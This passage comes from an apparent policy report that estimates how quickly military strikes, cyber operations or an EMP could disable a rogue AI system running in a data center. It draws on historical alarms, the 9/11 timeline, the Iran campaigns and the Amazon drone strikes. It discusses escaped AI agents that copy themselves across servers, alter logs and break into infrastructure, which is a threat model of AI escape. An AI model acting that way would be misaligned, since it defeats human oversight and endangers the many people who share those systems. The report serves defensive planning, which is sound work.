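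Crews also resolved alarms about real missiles by measuring their paths. In March 1980, the possible path of one of two Soviet missiles briefly included Alaska, Canada and part of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the emergency conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

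In most of these cases, people could resolve the alarm within minutes because they could check it against a second source that did not share its fault. The record is still weak evidence that the next alarm will end well. Scott Sagan, a political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argues that officials might have reacted more strongly in 1979 or 1980 if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if political tension had been worse.

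### Fighters on quick-reaction alert

NATO keeps fighters on alert around the clock, and its usual standard is that they take off within 15 minutes of the order. Pilots and ground crews live close to the aircraft during their shift, and ground controllers direct the pilots toward radar contacts. NATO counted more than 300 such takeoffs in response to Russian military aircraft in 2023, mostly over the Baltic region. The pilots almost always identify and escort the other aircraft, so these intercepts seldom test how long a decision to shoot would take.

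Even 15 minutes can be too long if fighters get the order to take off only when an intruder crosses the border. On September 19, 2025, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, according to Estonia's government; Russia denied the violation. Italian F-35s on NATO duty in Estonia responded. Fighters can meet such a flight in time only because radars and neighboring air forces track it before it reaches the border.

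Drones are harder for fighters to stop, because small, slow, low-flying targets are difficult to find and a missile fired over a village can do more damage than the drone. On the night of September 9 to 10, 2025, Russian drones entered Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland had recorded 19 violations of its airspace between about 11:30 in the evening and 6:30 in the morning. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s, supported by an Italian radar aircraft, shot down three drones and probably a fourth. Most of the others came down by themselves. The fighters were in the air for much of the night, so takeoff time had little to do with this result.

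Romanian pilots faced the same problem three days later. Two F-16s followed a Russian drone that stayed in Romanian airspace for about 50 minutes. The pilots had permission to shoot it down but held their fire because of the risk to people and property below, and the drone left undamaged.

### September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, fighter crews on alert faced a threat they had not prepared for. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for Congress and the president, published the times in its 2004 report. The military's first point of contact was the Northeast Air Defense Sector, a NORAD command post in New York state. All times are a.m. Eastern.

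| Flight | Hijackers take over | Air defenders learn of the hijacking | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | About 8:14 | 8:37 | 8:46 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 9:03 | 9:03 | None |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | Told at 9:34 only that it was missing | 9:37 | None |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None; 4 minutes after the crash |

On September 11, 2001, air traffic controllers in Boston heard a hijacker's voice at 8:24 and reached the air defenders at 8:37. Two F-15s at Otis Air Force Base in Massachusetts received the order to take off at 8:46, within a minute of the first crash, and were airborne at 8:53. Fighters at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia received their order at 9:24 and took off at 9:30. The two launches thus took seven and six minutes from the order, well within today's NATO standard.

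Locating the aircraft was harder because the hijackers of American 11 had switched off its transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar. Air defenders were still searching their screens when the plane hit the World Trade Center. Without a target, the Otis pilots went to military airspace off Long Island. They reached Manhattan at 9:25, 32 minutes after takeoff and 22 minutes after the second crash.

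The Langley fighters took off because of an error. At 9:21 someone had told the air defenders that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington, although it had crashed 35 minutes earlier. The pilots then flew east over the ocean, partly because nobody had told them what the threat was. The lead pilot thought it might be a Russian attack. The fighters were about 150 miles from the Pentagon when American 77 struck it.

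Permission to shoot down hijacked aircraft came last. Vice President Dick Cheney gave it between about 10:10 and 10:15, after United 93 had already crashed. The order reached the air defense sector at 10:31, but its commanders did not pass it to the pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. The two takeoffs together took 13 of the 137 minutes between the first hijacking and the order's arrival at the sector.

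NORAD officials later maintained that they would have stopped United 93 before it reached Washington. The commission doubted this because it estimated that the aircraft would have arrived between 10:13 and 10:23, before the shoot-down order reached the sector. The passengers, who fought the hijackers, knew much more about the threat than the air defenders did.

The commission also found that the existing procedures did not suit the attack. They were based on the assumptions that a hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify, that there would be time to pass a request through several offices, and that the hijackers would want to land. Each assumption had a basis in earlier hijackings. An armed force planning for AI incidents has fewer past cases to draw on and could easily make similar mistakes.

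### Which conditions an AI threat meets

The five conditions behind a fast nuclear launch can serve as a checklist for other forces too.

| Condition | Missile attack | September 11 | AI system in a data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated sensors | Present | Partial: radar lost track of the aircraft | Missing |
| One decision-maker | Present | Unclear in practice | Present for US nuclear weapons, unsettled for most other measures |
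| Prepared options | Present | Prepared for another kind of hijacking | No published strike plan |
| Fixed, known target | Present | Missing | Fixed once found |
| Crews on duty | Present | Present | Present |

Only the last condition clearly holds. No satellite can detect that an AI agent has escaped its operators, and the first signs are likely to be an unusual login or a failed service. The owner may misread such a sign, as OpenAI's staff did for more than a week after the alert about their internal server. By comparison, a missile warning crew has three minutes to make its first assessment.

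The lack of a second sensor may be even more serious. Officers rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980 because satellites and radars did not detect the attack shown on a computer display. Investigators of an AI incident rely heavily on computer records, which the attacker may have altered. They can look for independent evidence, such as a data center's power use or records from another company's network. But power use only shows that machines are busy, and officers do not yet have an agreed procedure for comparing such evidence within minutes.

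A data center cannot move, so it meets half of the condition about targets. Once investigators have the right address, planners can treat it much like any other building. On Blair's figures, a land-based missile would then hit it roughly 33 to 43 minutes after the president's decision, which is about 0.3 percent of the nine days that attribution took in the Hugging Face case.

Nuclear missiles are a poor choice for reasons other than time. A warhead would kill people far beyond the data center. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, so a strike on a misidentified target could not be stopped. Other nuclear powers might misread the launch as an attack on themselves. Blair expects the United States to leave its land-based missiles out of a strike on North Korea because they would have to fly over Russia, and a strike on a data center in that part of Asia would raise the same problem. Using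 a nuclear explosion's electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics is a separate proposal with its own difficulties.

Fighters avoid most of these dangers, but those on quick-reaction alert usually carry air-to-air missiles. To attack a building, crews would normally have to fit bombs and plan a different mission. An estimate of the time needed to strike a data center therefore should not use a 15-minute takeoff time.

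Fighters on alert can respond quickly enough if an AI system is flying aircraft or drones. Radar detects a drone the same way whether a person or a program steers it, and existing air defense rules may cover it before anyone has established who is responsible. Fighters could stop individual machines while investigators look for the system directing them. For a sense of scale, air defenses in Poland shot down three or four of about 19 drones over seven hours, with allied fighters already in the air.

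## Air and missile strikes: from order to impact

A strike on a data center would normally use bombs dropped from aircraft or missiles fired from ships, bombers or the ground. Air forces plan most such strikes over several days, but they can strike within minutes of finding a target if an armed aircraft is already flying nearby. Anyone estimating the time to impact has to know which situation applies before looking up a weapon's speed.

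### Deliberate targeting and the daily order

Deliberate targeting starts from the aims of a campaign and works down to individual bombs. The Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on the subject, describes a cycle of six phases:

1. The commander states what the campaign should achieve.
2. Analysts study possible targets, work out what each one does for the enemy, and rank them.
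3. Planners compare the weapons that could produce the wanted effect and estimate the danger to civilians.
4. The commander decides which targets to attack and assigns forces.
5. Crews plan the missions and fly them.
6. Analysts assess the results and recommend whether to strike again.

Air units receive their part of this plan through the air tasking order, a schedule of each unit's targets, weapons and times. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*, an order normally covers 24 hours, and detailed planning generally starts 72 hours before that. While crews fly Monday's missions, planners may be finishing Tuesday's order and choosing targets for Wednesday and Thursday. An ordinary request that arrives on Monday would therefore usually be met on Thursday.

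The three days are mostly for coordination. Bombers may need tankers to refuel them, other aircraft to jam enemy radars and fighters to protect them, and planners have to divide a limited number of each among missions. Planners can add an urgent strike at short notice, but they usually have to take aircraft from another mission.

The U.S. Air Force says 72 hours is not a minimum, though people sometimes treat it as one. Under its *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, targeting is deliberate when there is enough time to put the target into the plan and dynamic when there isn't, regardless of whether the target is fixed or mobile. A data center that investigators identify at noon and ministers want hit by midnight is therefore a dynamic target, even though it can't move.

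Planners can also finish their work long before a strike. Deliberate targeting includes planned targets that aircraft attack only when called. In principle, staff could prepare a file on a building months ahead, with its coordinates, a suitable weapon and an estimate of collateral damage, leaving only approval, arming and flight for the crisis. But planners would have to guess which building to study, and a system that escapes its operators may end up in a building that nobody listed.

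### Dynamic targeting in six steps

For targets that turn up late, US and NATO forces follow a six-step sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The last column applies this sequence to a data center.

| Step | What happens | In the case of a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor or an informant points to a possible target | Investigators report that the attack seems to come from a certain site |
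| Fix | Analysts confirm what the target is and exactly where | They match the machines to one building and its coordinates |
| Track | Someone keeps watching so that the target isn't lost | The building stays put, but the software may leave |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon and an aircraft, check the rules and the danger to civilians, and get approval | The same, with a host government to consult if the site is abroad |
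| Engage | The crew receives the order and releases the weapon | The same |
| Assess | Analysts check the result | They check the building and also whether the attack has stopped |

The sequence can take minutes when the aircraft is already in the air, carrying bombs that suit many kinds of targets, and its crew is waiting for an assignment. This eliminates the launch step and most of the travel step. Keeping one aircraft on patrol all day is expensive because it requires several aircraft and crews in rotation, as well as tankers and a base in the region. Air forces do this during wars but seldom otherwise.

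Tracking is the step that changes most when the target is an AI system. An aircraft crew can see a truck drive away, but it cannot see that the attacking software in a data center has copied itself to another country, because the building looks the same from above.

### Launch times, travel times and ranges

The times in the table are for a crew that already has an approved target. Travel times are based on published speeds, and launch times are rough estimates that vary with the unit's alertness.

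| Means | Order to launch | Travel time | Range | Forces needed nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed aircraft on patrol | None | About 1 minute per 15 km | The area around the patrol | Aircraft in the air, tankers, a regional base |
| Strike fighters at a regional base | Hours, to plan and fit bombs | About 1 hour per 900 km | About 1,000 km without refueling | A base within range |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Minutes to hours | Under 2 hours at full range | About 1,600 km | A ship or submarine within range |
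| Long-range bombers from the United States | Hours if armed and crewed, otherwise a day or more | About 18 hours to Iran | Worldwide with refueling | No base, but tankers along the route |
| Conventional hypersonic missiles | Minutes to hours | Up to about 30 minutes | Roughly 1,000 to 2,800 km, depending on the type | A launcher within range |
| One-way attack drones | Minutes to hours | About 1 hour per 180 km | Up to about 2,000 km | A launch site within range |

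Bombers are the only option that doesn't need a nearby launcher, but they take the longest to arrive. In the hypothetical fast attack, officials had 22 hours left after noticing it. If a bomber needs 18 hours to reach the target, officials would have four hours to find the machines, approve the strike and get the bomber off the ground.

A ship that is out of range must first sail closer to its target. At 50 kilometers per hour, which is fast for a warship, each 1,000 kilometers adds 20 hours, so a distant destroyer may take longer to strike than a bomber based on another continent.

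Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. Russia has fired two types that it calls hypersonic, Kinzhal and Zircon, at Ukraine with conventional warheads, and China has the DF-17 in service. The United States is behind both countries. Its Army missed a target of fielding its first battery of Dark Eagle missiles by the end of 2025 and then aimed for early 2026. The Navy's version for destroyers is due later. An estimate for late 2026 should include Dark Eagle only if someone has confirmed that the battery is operational and within range.

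Over 1,600 kilometers, a hypersonic missile would arrive only about an hour and a half before a Tomahawk. That difference could determine whether a strike hits someone about to leave a house, but it would matter much less after an investigation as long as the nine days in the Hugging Face case.

### Four strikes with published times

Officials have given times for several real operations, but they start the clock at different points.

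| Case | Already in place | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plans against Osama bin Laden, 1998–1999 | Vessels with cruise missiles within range | Roughly 4 to 6 hours from decision to impact |
| Baghdad restaurant, April 7, 2003 | A bomber in the air over Iraq | About 45 minutes from intelligence to impact |
| Iranian nuclear sites, June 21, 2025 | More than 15 years of study of the main site | About 18 hours 40 minutes from takeoff to first bomb |
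| Opening of the campaign against Iran, February 28, 2026 | Months to years of planning, 30 days of moving forces | 9 hours 37 minutes from final order to first strikes |

These operations can't be reliably ranked by speed because the 2025 interval leaves out the order, while the 2003 interval includes part of the identification.

#### Bin Laden, 1998 to 1999

After al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa on August 7, 1998, the CIA learned that the group's leader, Osama bin Laden, was expected at a camp near Khost, Afghanistan. US Navy vessels fired cruise missiles at camps there on August 20. The 9/11 Commission reported that the missiles killed 20 to 30 people and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours.

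The Navy then kept vessels with cruise missiles within range, so that no ship would have to sail first. Even so, former officials put the time between a decision in Washington and impact at roughly four to six hours, though their accounts differ. The flight over Pakistan took up to about two hours, and most of the rest was spent passing on the order and preparing the missiles. To order a strike at noon, the president therefore needed to know where bin Laden would be in the late afternoon.

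The commission describes three later occasions on which officials considered firing:

- **December 1998.** The CIA reported that bin Laden would spend the night of December 20 at the governor's residence in Kandahar. The president's senior advisers decided against a strike because they doubted the intelligence and feared killing civilians.
- **February 1999.** He was thought to be visiting a hunting camp in the southern desert. The military began preparing on February 8, and the next day imagery confirmed the camp but also showed an official aircraft of the United Arab Emirates. Officials worried about killing an Emirati prince. By February 12 bin Laden had apparently left.
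- **May 1999.** Several sources reported his movements around Kandahar for five days and nights. The missiles were ready, but the order was to stand down.

The United States probably missed the first opportunity, in August, because of the delay of a few hours. The delay does not explain February or May, when bin Laden stayed in one area for days. It still influenced those decisions, because an official who must predict a person's location six hours ahead will want better intelligence than one who can watch him until impact. The United States later reduced this problem by fitting missiles to Predator drones, so the aircraft that found a person could also attack him.

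The equivalent for an AI system is a forecast of where it will be running at impact. If agents can move to new machines within two hours, a confirmed location is a poor basis for aiming a weapon that takes six hours to arrive.

#### Baghdad, April 7, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence received a report that Saddam Hussein was meeting officials at or near a restaurant in the Mansour district of Baghdad. A B-1B bomber had just refueled over western Iraq. Its crew received the coordinates and dropped four 2,000-pound bombs 12 minutes later. The Pentagon estimated that about 45 minutes passed between the intelligence report and the impact.

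The aircraft took about a quarter of the time. People spent the other 33 minutes judging the report, working out the coordinates, getting approval and passing on the order. This is close to the best case for a strike by a crewed aircraft, since the war had already settled the legal and political questions and the bomber was available.

The bombs hit the coordinates but did not kill Saddam. Human Rights Watch estimated that they killed 18 civilians. American soldiers captured Saddam eight months later. Estimates should therefore use the 45-minute figure only for the time to impact.

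#### The bomber raid of June 2025

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the times of this raid at a Pentagon briefing the next day. Seven B-2 bombers left the United States around midnight Eastern time, while others flew west over the Pacific as decoys. At about 5 p.m., a submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawks at a site near Isfahan. The first B-2 released its bombs over the underground enrichment plant at Fordow at 6:40 p.m. The attack on all three nuclear sites was over by 7:05 p.m. More than 125 US aircraft took part.

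The flight lasted less than a day, but at a second briefing Caine described a much longer preparation. In 2009 an officer of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which studies weapons of mass destruction, saw intelligence on construction in the mountains at Fordow. He and a colleague studied this one target for more than 15 years. They concluded that the United States had no weapon that could destroy it, so they worked with others to develop one, a 30,000-pound bomb. The bombers dropped 14 of these in the raid.

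Striking an ordinary data center above ground would not require a special bomb or such a study. Arranging the tankers, decoys, escorts and submarine would still take time, especially if the country had working air defenses. The 18 hours probably covers the travel step for a bomber based in the United States, and the launch step could add anything from hours to weeks.

#### The campaign of 2026

Operation Epic Fury, the US part of the 2026 war with Iran, has the clearest published interval between an order and a strike. In Iran Watch's briefing transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine says the final order reached Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, at 3:38 p.m. Eastern time on February 27. The first strikes began at 1:15 a.m. on February 28. In between, crews rehearsed their missions and loaded the last weapons, and two aircraft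 carrier groups moved toward their launching points.

The forces probably needed less than these 9 hours and 37 minutes. Caine said the timing depended on a "trigger event" by the Israeli military, apparently the attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The interval therefore includes time spent waiting for the right moment, and the forces could have launched some weapons earlier.

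However, much of the launch step was finished before the order. Over the previous 30 days, the military had moved hundreds of fighters, dozens of tankers and thousands of people into position, and one of the carriers had crossed the Atlantic. Caine described the strikes as the result of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets. B-2s again flew 37-hour round trips from the United States, so a bomber that left after the final order could not have been over Iran when the first strikes began.

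### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

In a sworn declaration to a US court, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited AI with helping US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours during the campaign. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. People may quote the figure as proof of how fast AI has made military strikes.

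The number of strikes is plausible. In a March 4 briefing, also on the Iran Watch site, Caine said that US forces had hit over 2,000 targets after 103 hours. Stanley's figure is therefore close to the total for the whole US campaign to that point, not for a part of it in which AI played an unusually large role.

His explanation of the number deserves more caution. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the declaration credits a government version of Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI, inside the Pentagon's targeting software. The government had an obvious reason to stress Grok's contribution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, was suing to stop gas turbines that power data centers for Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) reports that the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case because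 those data centers support military operations.

Other accounts give Anthropic's models the main role. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington institute, writes in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Anthropic's models had powered the software's language functions until then. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reported that Anthropic's Claude was among the language models installed and had become central to the campaign. Both Grok and Claude may have been in use, but the sources do not support crediting Grok alone.

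#### What the software does

The software, the Maven Smart System from the data company Palantir, puts the steps of dynamic targeting on one screen. Image-recognition models scan drone video and satellite pictures and draw a labeled box around each possible target, and an analyst checks the label. The program then ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. Stanley has said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people carrying information from one to the next.

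Much of the time saved had previously gone to clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Central Command told Manson that AI did the first screening of data in the Iran campaign, which freed people for higher-level analysis and verification.

The best published measurement comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to CSIS, an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the team of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller team needed about one percent of the people, but the comparison doesn't show that it was faster.

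#### Software or earlier lists?

Some of the pace came from preparation. Caine's remark about years of planning referred to these targets, and by the third day he counted "hundreds of pre-planned targets" among those destroyed. The number of strikes per day is also consistent with this. The averages for the second and last periods below are calculated from the published totals.

| Period | Targets struck per day |
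|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 |
| Hours 24 to 103 | About 300 |
| After three weeks | 300 to 500 |
| Average over 38 days | About 340 |

The figure after three weeks is a CSIS estimate quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), and the last is based on the total of 13,000 targets in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The pace fell by about two-thirds after the first day. If software had been the main limit on speed, the pace should have held up, since the software was still there. A military working through a finished list, with missiles loaded and the enemy surprised, would produce this pattern, but so might other causes, such as the change from long-range missiles to bombs that Caine described on the fourth day.

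Comparison with earlier wars also casts doubt on whether software had a large effect on the opening day. According to CSIS, 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening as nearly double the scale of the 2003 attack on Iraq, which planners managed without Maven. The two claims may use different measures, but they are hard to reconcile if both refer to the number of targets hit.

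The argument that software explains the pace of strikes is stronger for the following weeks. US forces carried out more than 300 strikes a day for over a month, which they could hardly have done from the original list alone. They had to find mobile missile launchers and check new sites, and Maven speeds up this work. Analysts may also have used Maven to compile the earlier lists, so preparation and software are not fully separate causes.

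No official has published how many of the 2,000 targets were on a list before February 27, so nobody outside the military can calculate how many were added later. Earlier planning and positioning probably explain most of the first day's pace, and software probably explains how a smaller staff could sustain it afterwards. Target lists can also become outdated. The first day's targets included a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor.

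#### Why the figure says little about one data center

Hitting two thousand targets in 96 hours works out to about one every three minutes. This strike rate doesn't measure response time, which is how long each target took from discovery to impact. A force could reach the same rate after preparing for a year.

A strike on a data center that investigators identified this morning would depend on that unknown time. Maven could help by collecting images of the site and ranking the aircraft within reach. But the sources it combines, such as drone video, radar and intercepted signals, show vehicles and buildings better than they show which server runs a particular program. Fitting the bombs and flying to the target would take as long as before.

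The Pentagon wants to shorten the planning further. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such project. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven by September. If these tools work as intended, they could cut hours from the launch step when the target is already known.

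They also make strike planning dependent on AI models. If the system out of control belonged to the same family as a model in the targeting software, commanders might want to switch that model off rather than trust its advice. Replacing it would take time. A Pentagon official quoted by CSIS said integrating a new model into classified networks takes a lot of work. In the meantime, staff would have to plan the strike partly by hand, with far fewer analysts than in 2003.

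### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

In the same war, Iran carried out what *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) calls the first known deliberate air strikes on data centers in a conflict. These strikes provide the best evidence so far of what happens to software when a weapon hits the building where it runs.

#### What was hit and what failed

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, each with at least three zones. A zone is a separate group of data centers with its own power and network, and the zones in a region are no more than 100 kilometers apart. If one data center fails, others normally take over its work. The drones struck facilities in two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates. In Bahrain, a drone landed near a third facility and damaged it.

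Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Local fire crews shut off the electricity and generators while they worked, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. About 60 of Amazon's services in the region were disrupted, and one zone in Bahrain had a long power outage. Banking, payment and delivery apps stopped working. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said its mobile app was down because of a regional IT disruption, but did not name Amazon.

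Physical damage to a few buildings caused local disruption for the customers who depended on them, while the rest of Amazon's cloud continued to work. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, contrasts this with earlier software faults at Amazon that interrupted services around the world.

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was a deliberate target because of its supposed support for enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon did not comment on the claim. The US military uses Amazon's cloud for some tasks, but Kahn found no public evidence on whether the strikes affected those tasks.

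#### How the news came out

Amazon first reported a disruption on March 1, about a day and a half after the US and Israeli attack began. It said at first that "objects" had struck the infrastructure. Confirmation that these were drones came nearly 36 hours after the first report, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Amazon may well have known earlier, so the 36 hours is only the delay in public confirmation.

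This case is still a useful warning for the confirm step. The outage was visible to everyone, but outsiders waited a day and a half for the owner to describe the cause. A government that strikes a data center abroad might depend on similar statements to learn which machines are still running.

#### Recovery and moving elsewhere

There is no single recovery time, because the buildings, the services and the data recovered separately.

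Amazon warned in its first full statement that it expected recovery "to be prolonged" (Bloomberg Law, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). By late on March 3, it said work at the Emirati sites was progressing. Its September statement showed that customers whose only copy of their data was at two of the sites lost it permanently.

Amazon advised the other customers to back up their data, move their applications to other regions and direct internet traffic away from the Emirates and Bahrain. Most had done so by September, but Amazon has not published an average time for such a move. The time generally depends on how much data a customer has to copy and whether a second site is already prepared. A company with a duplicate system already running can switch in minutes, while one that has to rebuild its systems from backups may need days or weeks.

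An AI system with a running duplicate could likewise resume within minutes, while a strike on the only copy would end it.

The March strikes in the Gulf also cut off people who were trying to pay bills or order food. A commercial data center may serve thousands of customers, and a bomb aimed at one program would cut off all of them.

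## Cyber operations, internet shutdown and electromagnetic pulse

Unlike a bomb on a shared data center, a cyber operation can, in principle, remove one program from a server and leave the others running. The travel step adds almost no time, because a command crosses the world in a fraction of a second. But the launch step can take months, because the attackers must first get inside the target's network.

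### Why access takes so long

To delete files on someone else's server, an operator needs a way in, such as a stolen password or an unrepaired software flaw. The operator then must gain administrator rights, learn which machines matter and work out what else will fail if those machines stop. This preparation applies to only one network. Crews can use the same bomb against a different building, but a password for one company's servers is usually useless at another company. The operator can also suddenly lose access if the owner changes the passwords or installs an update.

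The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington institute, says a sophisticated cyberattack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labor. CNAS (2025) cites this as one reason cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, since planners must coordinate them with the rest of a military campaign well in advance. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, says major cyber campaigns take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months.

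These figures apply when the owner of the machines can't or won't help. A cooperative cloud company has administrator access to its own servers and can stop a program without hacking. An estimator should therefore ask who controls the machines before adding months to the launch step. Even a cooperative owner can be slow, though. OpenAI's effort to shut down its own models lasted ten days.

### Islamic State's media network, 2016

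The best-documented military case is Operation Glowing Symphony, in which US Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State's online media network. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the planning from declassified orders.

| Date | Event | Days since the task force was formed |
|---|---|---|
| April 12, 2016 | Cyber Command sets out a general idea of the mission | −23 |
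| May 5, 2016 | An order creates the task force, ARES | 0 |
| September 12, 2016 | Planners set out goals and ways to measure success | 130 |
| November 8, 2016 | Strategic Command's order authorizes the operation | 187 |
| July 1, 2017 | A message extends the operation | 422 |

The task force spent the spring and summer breaking into ISIS's network, according to interviews with participants in WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019). The operators got in using deceptive emails and other methods, then set up ways to return and searched for passwords. One of them, a Marine reservist identified only as Neil, had noticed that ISIS ran its worldwide distribution through just ten core accounts and servers.

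Many of those servers were outside Syria and Iraq and also held other people's data. The task force spent months on small missions to prove that it could delete the group's files without touching other data on the same machine, such as hospital records. Anyone planning an operation against an AI agent in a commercial cloud would have to give the same kind of proof.

On the first night, almost nothing happened for six minutes because the connection was slow. Results began to come in over the next few minutes, and operators then worked through their target list for five or six hours. To get into one account, they needed to answer a security question about the name of its owner's pet, which could have blocked the next 20 or 30 targets. An analyst who had studied the man for a year knew that he always answered "1-2-5-7".

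The 187 days included both technical preparation and a dispute between agencies. Internal documents obtained by the National Security Archive show that at least one other agency formally objected to the plan, and the dispute reached senior officials in the Obama administration. The preparation and the dispute overlapped, and the published dates aren't enough to tell how long each took. They do show that a force starting from nothing took about six months to be ready and authorized, and then about ten minutes to have its first effect.

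Confirmation was also slow. The operators could see at once that they had deleted a folder or changed a password, but they could not tell as quickly whether the group could rebuild. According to The Washington Times (2020), Cyber Command wrote assessments 30 and 120 days after the launch and judged the operation successful. People who knew of later reviews told NPR that most of the media servers were still down after six months.

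The operation probably contributed to this, but ground forces were driving the group out of its territory at the same time. Martelle cites a study in which English-language extremist activity on Twitter dropped markedly around November 2016 and did not recover. The timing is consistent with the operation having an effect, but a correlation on one platform is modest evidence.

The group also had trouble replacing what it lost, because it had plenty of cash but few credit cards or bank accounts for renting new servers. An AI system with stolen cloud credentials might not have this problem. Before the task force existed, Cyber Command had knocked out individual servers and seen new ones appear almost immediately. That earlier experience is the more worrying precedent for dealing with an AI system that can copy itself.

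### Venezuela, January 2026

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026) reports that the final order came at 10:46 p.m. Eastern time the previous evening, after months of planning. Officials have confirmed that the mission included cyber operations, but they have confirmed very little about what those operations did.

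General Caine said that forces began "layering different effects" from Space Command, Cyber Command and others as the helicopters neared the coast, according to Breaking Defense's *Overwatch from space, cyber ops foundational to Maduro mission* (2026). U.S. Cyber Command confirmed that it integrated cyber effects and intelligence with the mission. An opening statement at an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) credited cyber effects in this raid and in both Iran operations described earlier.

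No one has officially confirmed that a cyberattack caused the blackout in Caracas. President Trump attributed the blackout to "a certain expertise we have". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’* cites a New York Times report that Cyber Command attacked the power grid and disabled radars, but two officials who testified on January 29 declined to discuss specific capabilities.

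*Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, points to other plausible causes: jamming aircraft, graphite bombs that short-circuit power equipment, and a grid that had been failing for years. The Modern War Institute's *Eight Military Takeaways from the Maduro Raid* adds reports that a network of people on the ground had placed jammers beforehand.

At the January hearing, Brigadier General Ryan Messer said that the Joint Staff had spent six months developing a "nonkinetic effects cell", a group that builds cyber operations and jamming into military plans. The cell covers operations anywhere in the world, so its six months of development are not a lead time for the cyberattack. The time needed to enter any Venezuelan network remains secret.

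RUSI thinks the United States almost certainly had access to Venezuelan networks before the raid, though perhaps only for spying. It also says that attackers have a reason to hold such access back, because a large attack can expose the weakness that let them in. A government with hidden access to a foreign data center might therefore hesitate to use it while an AI incident still looks minor, even though the operation would be most useful then.

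### Whether AI shortens the preparation

Cyber operations that have taken months to prepare may take less time in future. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts has limited large cyber operations more than anything else, and that AI agents will ease it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI available in April 2026 made offensive skills accessible to many more people than the models of 2025 had. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had administrator-level access within 13 hours of their first command there.

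Those agents worked that fast without having to pass the checks a military operation needs, such as showing that other customers' data would survive. Sulmeyer names two more obstacles, the difficulty of predicting an attack's effects and the complexity of secrecy rules, and expects AI to affect some of the three more than others. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that a new operation against an uncooperative owner would take days if AI agents find a way in quickly and commanders accept more risk, and months if the network is well defended.

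### Three options with worldwide reach

A cyber operation against known servers is of little use if nobody knows where most copies of the AI are. Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the extreme case of an AI system that has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic danger to people and to the US government. He chose three measures that could conceivably reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out quickly, without lengthy talks with other countries: electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI tools.

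The paper is a preliminary feasibility study rather than a plan. Gruetzemacher was one of its peer reviewers, so any agreement between his framework and Vermeer isn't fully independent support.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon detonated at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. These voltages can damage electronics or force them to restart. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so power lines and the equipment attached to them are especially exposed.

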